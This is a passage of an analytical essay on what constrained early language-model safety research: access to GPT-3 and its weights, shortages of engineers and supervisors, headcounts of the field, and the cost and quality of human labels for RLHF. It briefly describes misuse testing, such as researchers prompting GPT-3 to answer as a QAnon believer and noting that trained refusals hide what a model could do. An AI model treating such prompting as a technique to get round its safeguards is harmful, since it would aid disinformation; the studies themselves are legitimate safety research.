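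The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy centre that Open Philanthropy had funded, also received free access. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), CSET staff tested GPT-3 on six tasks from disinformation campaigns. In one test, survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. CSET also reported fine-tuning results, so its access may have gone beyond an ordinary account. Some people got access for work that had little to do with safety. *What's in a Measurement?*, a 2021 paper on extracting measurements from scientific text, thanks OpenAI for beta access and a second round of free credits. The independent writer Gwern used a beta account mainly for poetry in *GPT-3*.

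Marcus and Davis (2020), two prominent critics of the claims made for language models, complained that August that OpenAI had not allowed them research access. They still published examples of GPT-3's mistakes, but the refusal shows the weakness of letting a company choose who examines its product. OpenAI had an understandable reason to start with groups it knew, but critics are useful examiners because they expect to find faults.

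For researchers who got access, the API removed other obstacles. To make GPT-2 write convincing extremist manifestos, CTEC had fine-tuned it for 10 to 12 hours on a rented machine, and the resulting model could write only manifestos. With GPT-3, McGuffie and Newhouse typed in three questions with conspiratorial answers about QAnon, and the model answered further questions as a believer would. These terrorism experts needed neither a cluster nor an engineer. For studies of this type, an account was very likely the binding constraint, since researchers with an account needed little else to produce a study.

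### OpenAI's three reasons, and the reply

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. First, the revenue would pay for its research, including work on safety and policy. Second, the models were very expensive to run, so publishing them would mostly have helped large companies. Third, OpenAI could cut off an API customer who produced spam or harassment, but it could not take back published weights.

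The cost argument is stronger than critics tended to acknowledge. Few university groups had the machines to run GPT-3, so for most of them an API account was more useful than the weights. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that publishing a model doesn't give people access to it if they lack the computing infrastructure to run it. The revenue argument also has some merit, because customers gave OpenAI data as well as money. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that customers had typed into the API.

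OpenAI's position on misuse had some outside support. McGuffie and Newhouse thought its preventive measures were strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 that lacked them. Sharing the weights with even a few partners would have increased the chance of a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. But CSET judged that foreign governments such as China's and Russia's could build a system like GPT-3 themselves, so withholding the weights mainly stopped people with less money and skill.

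EleutherAI replied that safety research itself needed open models. In *Why release a large language model*, the group accepts a trade-off but says it is "quite certain" that releasing a GPT-3-like model would do more good than harm, because more safety research would follow. EleutherAI had a stake in this conclusion, since building such a model was its main project. The claim also depends on how many researchers had the hardware to use one.

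Running costs and the risk of misuse don't explain very well why OpenAI withheld the weights of the smaller versions of GPT-3, which leaves the commercial reason. The version with 1.3 billion parameters needs about 2.6 GB of memory and would have run on a single GPU. It was also smaller than the GPT-2 model that OpenAI had published in 2019 with little sign of misuse. The loss to research was modest, because GPT-2 was available at a similar size and EleutherAI published comparable models in 2021.

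The reasons also don't rule out lending the full model to a few vetted groups, as OpenAI had been willing to do with GPT-2. A handful of universities had the machines to use it. For interpretability researchers there, the obstacle was lack of access to large models, and the end of the waiting list did not remove it.

### Whether a funder could have bought access

Before November 2021, a donor could not simply pay for OpenAI accounts. OpenAI gave several groups free access, so price was hardly the problem. Money would have helped only if it had changed what OpenAI was willing to do.

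Microsoft's experience shows that a large enough deal could get the model itself. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). That was 25 times what effective-altruist donors gave to all AI safety work that year. In September 2020, Microsoft obtained a licence to use GPT-3 in its own products. According to an encyclopedia article on EncycloSearch, Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, and no other outsider had access to the underlying model. If the terms did forbid sharing the weights, a donor would have had to reach an agreement before September 2020, within about four months of GPT-3's announcement.

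A research licence should have been far cheaper than a commercial one, because a university studying bias takes no customers from OpenAI. The GPT-2 licence was free, but negotiating and supervising it took staff time, which a donor could have paid for. Solaiman and colleagues had suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, and cited genomics, where scientists already share sensitive data in a similar way. Two full-time staff at Cottier and colleagues' median of $330,000 a year, plus lawyers and some security work, would have cost roughly $1 million a year. That is a guess, but the larger donors could have paid even twice that.

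Whether OpenAI would have accepted is much less certain. Open Philanthropy was in the best position to ask, since its grant to OpenAI had come with a seat on the board, but what it asked for in private is unknown. Donors could more easily have funded organizations that OpenAI already wanted to work with. CSET is an example, although Open Philanthropy set it up for much broader purposes and the grant may not have been why it got free access. Funding such organizations would have produced more prompt-based studies, but would not have given researchers access to the model weights.

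Placing researchers inside OpenAI might have worked better for the projects that needed weights. A visitor could have used the model, the cluster and the engineers' help, while a university with the weights would still have had to find a cluster and engineers. Ariel Herbert-Voss was something of a precedent, as a co-author of both the GPT-3 paper and Solaiman and colleagues' paper, which lists Herbert-Voss under Harvard University. Three such placements would have cost about $1 million a year at the same median, and less if the visitors were students.

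The arrangement had drawbacks. A visitor would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to publish, and colleagues at home could not have repeated the experiments. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired the candidate itself, the donor would only have saved the company a salary. Still, a capable researcher paid by someone else seems to be what OpenAI was most likely to accept from a donor in 2020.

### Access programs today

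OpenAI still offers people who study its models up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program. The credits are valid for 12 months, and OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. A grant of $1,000 is enough for a serious prompt-based study. If Gehman and colleagues ran all of their roughly 99,000 prompts through one model, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, they generated at most 50 million tokens. Excluding the charge for the prompts, the same experiment would cost less than $1,000 at any price below $20 per million tokens.

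In 2026, OpenAI began a much larger program with a different purpose. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free use of OpenAI's most advanced public models to 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), each researcher gets a year of access roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription. The program is meant to help people use the models for science, mathematics and engineering, and researchers who want to study the models themselves get the same tools as biologists.

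This program soon had a waiting list as well. According to a letter to staff from the University of Oklahoma (2026), OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and put new applicants on the list from 10 August. It planned to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery, so each person would have about a 15% chance if everyone is eligible. Applicants must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers with a recent paper on a preprint server, and students can join only by invitation. CTEC, a terrorism research centre, would probably not have qualified.

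Neither program gives access to the weights, internal activity or training text of OpenAI's closed models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the risks of publishing weights, lists what outside safety researchers can do with them, including studying a model's internals, fine-tuning it in any way and using "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual trained refusals. Refusals get in the way of misuse research because they hide what a model could do for someone who got around them. The Researcher Access Program lists interpretability among its interests and asks applicants how the models work "mechanistically", but a researcher who wants to answer that by looking inside a model has to use one with public weights, as Gehman and colleagues did in 2020.

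## The view that skilled people were the limit

A group with a cluster and a model's weights still needed people who could run experiments on them. In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, a new AI laboratory focused on safety, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work, although it also wanted more researchers and operations staff. Several other safety organizations had told him they felt the same.

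### The engineers Anthropic wanted

Jones argued that before GPT-3's release, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. After it, they could look for some of the same problems in a real model and try to fix them. But the experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work on programs of that size.

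Jones proposed that readers test themselves by asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. Researchers use these libraries, such as PyTorch, to build and train models. Jones chose this task because it closely resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. Candidates did not need to know machine learning beforehand, since he thought a programmer with the right mathematics could learn enough in a few months. When he met people in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a careful answer.

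One reader objected that a good engineer might fail for lack of an idea, because finding something worth adding to a library takes long familiarity with its faults. Another was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most people at effective-altruist meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many of them did not know about the jobs, and that few had worked on numerical programs or on programs that run across many machines. Anthropic also contributed to the shortage by wanting its engineers in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month, which Jones admitted lost it some candidates.

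A third reader asked why the engineers had to care about safety, since a company like Anthropic ought to attract plenty who did not. Jones's criteria are unclear on this. He listed concern about AI safety as a useful extra, alongside experience with distributed systems, yet he made a person's views on AI half of his test. The difference would have mattered to a donor, because a laboratory with enough money could have hired some of the many good software engineers who had no interest in safety, but engineers who did care were far fewer, and higher pay would not quickly have produced more.

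### Four shortages behind the word "talent"

Engineers who could train large models were scarce mainly because the work was new. Engineering also took up more of a research project than outsiders might have expected. According to Jones, the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the code its programs used to exchange requests.

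Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in March 2021 that a strong software engineer from the effective-altruism movement could plausibly retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing to projects that tried to make models like GPT-3 as helpful as they could be. She wanted many more of these projects. Much of the work would be programming, managing contractors and solving practical problems, so several people could work under one lead researcher. Her estimate was based on judgment, but it is close to what Jones thought. If it was right, an engineer who began retraining when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 could have been useful by mid-2021.

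That engineer would also have needed a job. Cotra's estimate assumed that organizations were ready to hire such people, but only a few offered roles of this kind, which Cotra called "a big bottleneck". Employers appeared slowly. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 13 technical safety groups that started before 2019, none that started in 2019, three from 2020 and nine from 2021. McAleese compiled the list in 2025 and may have missed groups that had closed by then. Many of the early groups did no work on language models, so a retrained engineer would have had even fewer places to go.

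Researchers who understood both machine learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, took longer to train than engineers. Cotra thought projects might need a lead researcher with the judgment to keep them focused on something useful. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's summarization project out of concern about the long-term risks of AI. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without him, nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

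Universities had many more machine-learning researchers, but they didn't necessarily ease this shortage. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* had the impression that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers with little useful to say about long-term alignment. The shortage was probably milder in research on bias and toxic language, where universities had experts.

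The essay's author thought the effective altruist part of the field had too few people who could guide and train juniors. Another essay, *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021), argues that this slows growth because new employees need supervision from someone who knows the work and whom the organization trusts. An organization can therefore hire only as fast as its experienced staff can supervise. That essay's author had questions about GPT-2 and GPT-3 but no time to test them, and estimated being able to supervise about one person doing so.

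A simple model shows how slowly supervisors multiply. If S supervisors each train m people, and a share r of those people go on to supervise others, then after one round of training there are

S × (1 + m × r)

supervisors. Ten supervisors with two trainees each, half of whom go on to supervise, become 20. *How to turn money into AI safety?* proposes training posts that last two to five years. If the first trainees had started in February 2019, a two-year program would have doubled the number of supervisors by early 2021, but a five-year one would have added none by the end of the period. Money could have paid for more trainees, but it could not have done much to shorten their training.

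### People waiting for a place

*How to turn money into AI safety?* rejects the view that talented people were the bottleneck. The essay follows a newcomer through the steps towards a paid research job. University courses fitted the subject badly, and few professors could guide a student who wanted to work on it. A newcomer who studied alone had little to show a funder. The existing organizations hired only a few people each, and founding a new one required a reputation the newcomer lacked. New organizations could therefore appear only as fast as people earned reputations in old ones and left. The essay's main remedy is paid training inside research groups, long enough for each trainee to finish work that is mostly their own. This would take some of the hosts' research time, so the essay calls for donors to fund it specifically.

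One commenter replied that the field was not ready to grow this way because nobody understood the problem well enough to know what a textbook should contain, which skills to teach, or how to divide the work among more people. This is a serious objection for theoretical alignment research. It is weaker for language-model research in 2021, because Cotra could already describe separate jobs for engineers, contractor managers and lead researchers, and OpenAI had divided its summarization project in much the same way. The commenter also conceded that funding many small, varied projects made sense at the current scale, but warned that with much more money, applicants would learn to look good to funders.

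Toon Alfrink's *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) put more of the blame on grantmakers. Alfrink argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people who couldn't find jobs in it. Alfrink estimated that 10 to 20 young organizations wanted to use that money to employ those people, but argued that understaffed grantmakers couldn't tell which organizations were good. One funder told a founder that it lacked the expertise to judge the project and relied on references instead. Another founder had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied. Alfrink first published the essay anonymously to avoid harming projects that might need those funders.

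The grantmakers who answered only partly agreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports work to build the effective altruism movement, had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. The fund funded about a quarter of them, and about half clearly fell short. The manager thought the real shortages were of mentoring and of people to seek out projects, but warned that other fields differed, so this is weak evidence about AI research. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that the easy grants had already been made and the remaining ones took more work. A typical applicant had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, structure the project and find a team.

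Another commenter, who was designing a system to evaluate proposals, thought the time of senior people with expert knowledge and good judgment was scarcest, especially for proposals on AI alignment. A reply pointed out that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the businesses they fund. But venture capitalists can eventually see whether a company makes money, and funders of alignment research had no such check.

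These replies bring the two views closer together, because the same few people could supervise a new researcher, vouch for an applicant and judge a difficult grant proposal. A shortage of senior people would look like a shortage of talent to an employer, and like a shortage of vetting or training to someone trying to enter the field.

### Unfilled posts and rejected applicants

People also proposed many other explanations. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) listed essays that blamed weak networks, individuals' aversion to risk, poor coordination of careers and shortages of specific skills. Choosing between these explanations requires an observation that only some of them would predict.

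*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes a definition by which an organization is short of talent, more than of money, if it can pay for more staff and has been actively hiring for a year but has found nobody suitable. Vacancies like this would support Jones. If supervision or vetting was the limit instead, employers would have turned away people who later did well elsewhere, or funders would have rejected good proposals because nobody had time to read them properly.

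Unfilled posts and rejected applicants can exist at once, so neither alone shows whether skilled people were the limit. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the median leader of an effective-altruist organization would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organizations hired only about 30 to 50 people in a year and turned away applicants who looked qualified. One explanation, from *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), is that many organizations and funders would have paid for researchers they could trust to do good work without much training or vetting. An applicant who needed a year of supervision could not easily get a job even where there was money for one.

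Many accounts describe rejected applicants, but few concern jobs in language-model safety research. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which helped prompt Alfrink's essay, describes 20 application processes and the strain of repeated rejections. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes Peter Hurford of the research group Rethink Priorities, who was turning down very strong applicants. It also found that a charity incubator could fill only 17 of its roughly 20 places for founders. These examples don't show whether a laboratory could find an engineer to train a large model.

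Jones also gave no figures that would settle it, such as how many engineers Anthropic had rejected or how long its posts had been open. Writing about more recent job advertisements, Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 open posts may be large and growing or may have only just started. Anthropic was new in 2021, so it would have had many posts to fill even if good engineers had been easy to find.

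Still, Jones and the critics were mostly describing different places. Jones wrote from a laboratory that had jobs, large models and colleagues who knew how to train them, so another good engineer could be useful almost immediately. The critics were thinking of people outside such laboratories, who often lacked an employer or a supervisor. It seems likely that a shortage of engineers limited research in a few laboratories by late 2021, and that shortages of senior people and jobs limited it more everywhere else. Better records of what happened to rejected applicants could change that judgment.

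### How many people there were

Counts from the period put the whole technical field at roughly 40 to 110 people. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* counts 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, with 37 of them known to work on alignment full-time. It also cites a review of safety research that covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) cites a Vox article that put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation that put it at fewer than 100 in 2021.

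McAleese's own count for 2022 was much higher, at about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. It came from a list of organizations, with staff numbers taken from their websites, employees, publications and LinkedIn. One reader thought the first estimate of 93 non-technical researchers should be about 55, and another noticed that several "independent" researchers were already listed under their employers. McAleese revised the lists in response.

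Growth explains only part of the jump from 50 to 300. McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year, and at that rate 50 people in 2020 would have become 82 in 2022. New groups probably made growth faster than usual in those two years, but much of the difference must come from whom each author counted.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, shows how much depends on academics. Hilton estimated the number of technical staff in three ways. A database of safety organizations gave 196, McAleese's lists gave 267, and a method that added a share of university research gave 580. The 90% interval for that last figure ran from 125 to 1,848. Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one high figure than an ordinary average does:

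(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312.

With governance and strategy staff, the total came to about 400.

| Year | Count | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 37 | Forum authors known to work full-time | *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* |
| 2020 | about 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Vox, cited by McAleese |
| 2021 | under 100 | Full-time technical researchers | A presentation cited by McAleese |
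| 2022 | about 400 | 300 technical, 100 other | McAleese |
| 2022–2023 | about 400 (200 to 1,000) | Technical and governance, some academics | Hilton |
| 2025 | about 1,100 | 600 technical, 500 other | McAleese |

The disagreement over academics is partly about what counts as safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning as safety and finds about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. If output grew steadily at the rate ETO reports, about 3,900 of those articles came out in 2019. The review of safety research for that year contained about 50 paper-sized pieces of work. Even people who agreed on the definition could make odd choices about what to include. In the comments on *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a collection of papers on the safety of very powerful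 AI, one university researcher couldn't see why it included a paper of theirs on verification but left out similar work by another group.

A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. One critic of the academic estimate thought the effective altruists' side of the field did about 70% of the work by value, although it was tiny compared with the academic side. McAleese's estimates leave out work on bias, so they exclude people like Gehman and Abid, who tested GPT-3 for toxicity and bias. They also include theorists who never used a language model. If a quarter of the 50 to 100 technical researchers in 2020 and 2021 worked mainly on language models, that makes 12 to 25 people. The quarter is a guess, and the total excludes researchers on bias and toxicity.

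It is unclear how much more research a larger field would have produced. McAleese used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly researchers publish:

number of people who publish X posts = C / X^n.

C is the number of people who publish exactly one post, and n is about 2.3 for the Alignment Forum. With C at 80, about 16 people would publish two posts and six would publish three. McAleese found that doubling C doubles the total output. But this assumes that the newcomers would include as many highly productive people as the existing researchers. If the most able people with an interest in safety had already joined, doubling the field would have less than doubled its output.

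Recent counts have the same problems. McAleese put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. A reader objected that this was the number of people at safety organizations, and that it missed many academics. The list also includes one organization twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Olson (2026) separately counted safety staff at the leading companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with only two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists, from six months earlier, give the other three companies 105 people in total, so McAleese and Olson were almost certainly counting different jobs.

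### What AI agents have changed

AI agents can now do much of the engineering that Jones was hiring for. MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some teams at leading AI companies reported that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents that could build an entire feature without help, which is close to what Jones's test required of a person.

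*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on MATS's interviews with 31 people, found that the large laboratories still wanted experienced experimenters to clear a backlog of experiments. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that demand was starting to shift as coding agents lowered the engineering barrier. Such an agent could have done some of the work of the engineers that a university group lacked in 2020, but the group would still have needed a computing cluster.

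The people MATS interviewed found that senior engineers used agents far better than junior ones did. A senior engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and corrects it, while a junior engineer often accepts the code and the team has to rewrite it later. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to value people who could choose research directions and check what the agents produced.

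Supervisors were still scarce. Even organizations with money were limited by how many juniors each senior researcher could mentor, so they mostly hired people who needed little supervision. These impressions come from a small number of interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. The forecasts may also be too slow. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that belief is right, agents may soon also do much of the choosing and planning of experiments.

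## The view that human labels were the limit

RLHF also needed people to compare the model's outputs. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the data and metrics for particular tasks were increasingly a bottleneck in training and evaluating language models. That supports the view that labels were the limit, but only for part of safety research. Interpretability and automated tests of toxicity needed no labelers. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's two summarization projects, because they collected similar numbers of labels in very different ways.

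### What 60,000 labels taught in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought the labels for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. For each label, a person chose the best of four outputs. Showing four at once saved time because the labeler had to read the original passage only once.

Simple tasks needed few labels. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 comparisons for each. Labelers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive. Using 20,000 comparisons hardly improved the results, with labelers preferring the resulting model to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time.

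Summarization went worse, even with up to 60,000 comparisons for each of two sources, news articles and Reddit posts. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 15,000 on 79% of posts but lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60%. On news, it beat the 30,000 model and narrowly lost to the 15,000 one. Training runs varied a lot, so these results are noisy, but they show no steady improvement with more labels. The 60,000 model also copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

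Part of the reason is that labelers had instructions to penalize made-up information but none about copying. When the original model copied a sentence, the summary was accurate, so labelers tended to choose it, and training made copying more common. Scale checked its freelancers' work by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed, and it removed people who did badly on them. This check catches carelessness but would miss a habit that the trusted labelers shared. The researchers also collected labels while the model was training, so by the time Scale spotted a poor labeler, the model might already have learned from that person's answers.

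To measure label quality, two of the researchers answered 100 questions from each of two tasks. The two agreed 62% of the time on sentiment (the positive-style task) and 61% on Reddit summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. For agreement between a researcher and one of Scale's labelers, the paper's main text gives 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, but a table in the appendix gives 44% and 38%. The table lists the main text's figures as agreement between pairs of labelers. The table is probably right, since it lists all the rates together with their margins of error. If so, the labelers on the Reddit task agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if many of them used the same shortcut. But the margin on the 38% is five points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

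### Closer supervision in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest.

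The labelers worked on a website that OpenAI had built. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so researchers could see who disagreed with whom. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. OpenAI paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished, which gave them less reason to take shortcuts.

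The result was 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also labeled, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Estimated agreement between labelers and researchers across all the training data was also 73%.

These rates look far better than those from 2019, but they measure a choice between two summaries, where chance is 50%. One rough correction is to ask how much of the possible agreement above chance people reached:

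(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Who compared Reddit summaries | 2019, four options | Corrected | 2020, two options | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

The corrected rates for two researchers are almost the same in both years, while the rate for a researcher and a labeler roughly tripled. It nearly doubled even using the 46% from the 2019 paper's main text. The correction can't account for the summaries coming from different models, or for the 2020 rates leaving out cases in which someone had no preference. Still, an improvement this large probably reflects better labeling.

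It is harder to say how much the better labels improved the summaries, because OpenAI also used larger models, collected labels in batches between training runs and changed the algorithm. No one trained the 2020 models on labels of 2019 quality.

The 2020 project also made the 2019 labelers look less careless. Even its trained labelers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary supplied with it. This time the researchers examined 143 of these judgments, including 20 in which the labeler had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the supplied summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 of them, it added information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers were generally right. Copying is a good way to summarize news, so part of the trouble in 2019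 came from the choice of task. For the 2020 project, OpenAI trained only on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences works badly.

### When more labels help

Extra labels can correct random mistakes. Suppose that each labeler agrees with the researchers with probability p, and that labelers make their mistakes independently. The majority of three labelers then agrees with the researchers with probability

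p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 72%, that gives 81%. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on comparisons that several people had labeled, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The smaller gain suggests that labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, perhaps because some were hard. If every labeler prefers copied text, asking three is no better than asking one.

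OpenAI usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Once supervision had dealt with the worst misunderstandings, doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points better at predicting labelers' choices. Removing the labels that labelers had been less sure about made the reward model worse, and removing the less reliable labelers' work did not help.

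### What the labels cost

At an assumed four minutes each, 64,832 comparisons take about 4,300 hours and, at an assumed $20 an hour, cost about $86,000. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a later OpenAI project, provides a check on the time. Many of the same labelers compared summaries of book passages that were slightly longer than the Reddit posts. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes for each comparison, so a single comparison took about four minutes in total. If they made three comparisons for one passage, the average fell to about 2.3 minutes.

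| Minutes per comparison | Hours | Cost at $10 an hour | At $20 | At $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2,500 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $101,000 |
| 4 | 4,300 | $43,000 | $86,000 | $173,000 |
| 10 | 10,800 | $108,000 | $216,000 | $432,000 |

Stiennon and colleagues report "thousands of labeler hours", which fits the first two rows best. The lowest time is probably too low, because their labelers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The wage is harder to estimate. A survey asked 21 labelers their nationality, a question they could skip. The largest groups were American and Filipino, and pay for online work differs a lot between the two countries.

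Market prices give a similar result. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human comparison of Reddit summaries costs $0.67, based on what Google's labeling service charged per word. At that price, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000, not including special training for the labelers. OpenAI also paid for training and for the comparisons it used to evaluate its models. If those added 50%, $86,000 would become about $130,000.

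To show that comparisons worked better than examples, OpenAI's researchers wanted to spend the same amount of labeler time on human-written summaries and train a model on those. They left this out because they considered it "prohibitively expensive." By the estimate above, it would have added roughly $86,000 in wages, enough for about 40,000 summaries at the 6.5 minutes that Wu and colleagues measured for reading a passage and writing a summary. OpenAI had recently paid to train GPT-3, so the company could have afforded it, but the team may have had a much smaller budget or may not have had time to supervise the work.

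Two later projects cost about as much. One was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports 21,548 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each, and 6,209 demonstrations, in which a person did the task for the model to imitate, which took about 15. Together these took about 5,100 hours, or $103,000 at $20 an hour. The contractors usually had a university degree, so the true wage may have been higher.

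For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, so the 33,207 training prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These are much less informative than the same number of separate judgments, because all the pairs from one prompt come from one person reading one set of answers. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning details of its training data that did not carry over to new cases. The number of rankings is a better measure of the labor. There were about 51,000, including those set aside for testing, and at an assumed ten minutes each they would have cost $170,000.

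### Wages and supervision

A donor could have paid any of these wage bills. The Reddit comparisons cost $86,000, which is about 0.2% of what effective-altruist donors gave to AI safety in 2019 and about a quarter of Cottier and colleagues' figure for a year of one researcher's time at a leading laboratory. Labels for a simple style task would have cost a few thousand dollars. A university group could have started without buying labels, because OpenAI published the 64,832 Reddit comparisons.

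Published labels described the outputs of particular models, so they were a poorer guide once training had changed what a model wrote. In 2019, labelers compared two Reddit models, one that had received fresh labels throughout training and one that had labels only for the original model's output. They preferred the first about two-thirds of the time. A group that wanted to train a new model well would probably have needed some labels of its own and someone to manage the labelers.

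Labelers had to be supervised by researchers, who were much harder to hire. Stiennon and colleagues say that ensuring quality took "significant researcher time" but don't count the hours. If researchers spent one hour for every ten that labelers worked, the 4,300 hours of labeling took about 430 hours of their time. At Cottier and colleagues' figure, that time is worth about $71,000, nearly as much as the labelers' wages. It would have kept one researcher busy for 11 weeks, in a field where perhaps 12 to 25 technical safety researchers worked mainly on language models. A donor who doubled the labeling budget would have made this shortage worse unless someone else could supervise.

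By 2021 researchers could hand off some of the work of finding and supervising labelers. Wu and colleagues often had a second labeler give detailed feedback on the first one's work, and let the first reply. For WebGPT, OpenAI started with ten contractors from Upwork and then expanded through Surge AI, a labeling company whose 46 contractors produced about three-quarters of the data. The researchers still checked trial work by hand and answered about 100 of the same questions as the labelers, which would have taken around 17 hours at the labelers' speed. They agreed with the labelers 74% of the time. Five contractors did about half the work, so good labelers may also have been scarce.

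More money could also have eased some of the limits on labeling. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons "for cost reasons", although several labels for each comparison would have shown where people disagreed. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations sparingly while adjusting their training settings, because the evaluations were noisy and expensive. Ziegler and colleagues could not easily repeat training runs with human labels to see which differences were due to chance. All three teams already had labeling systems, so a larger budget would have bought some additional research without much more supervision.

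For a group new to this kind of work, supervising labelers seems to have been a tighter limit than paying them, though wages seem to have been a modest limit for a group that had already learned how to do it. That makes the shortage of labels largely another effect of the shortage of experienced people.

### Outputs that people could not easily judge

Labels were a harder limit on tasks where a person could not quickly tell which output was better. To judge a summary of a novel, a labeler would normally have to read the novel. Wu and colleagues instead had a model summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each step, a labeler compared summaries of only the text the model had been given, which took minutes. The team estimated that having labelers read the whole book would make each label more than 50 times as expensive.

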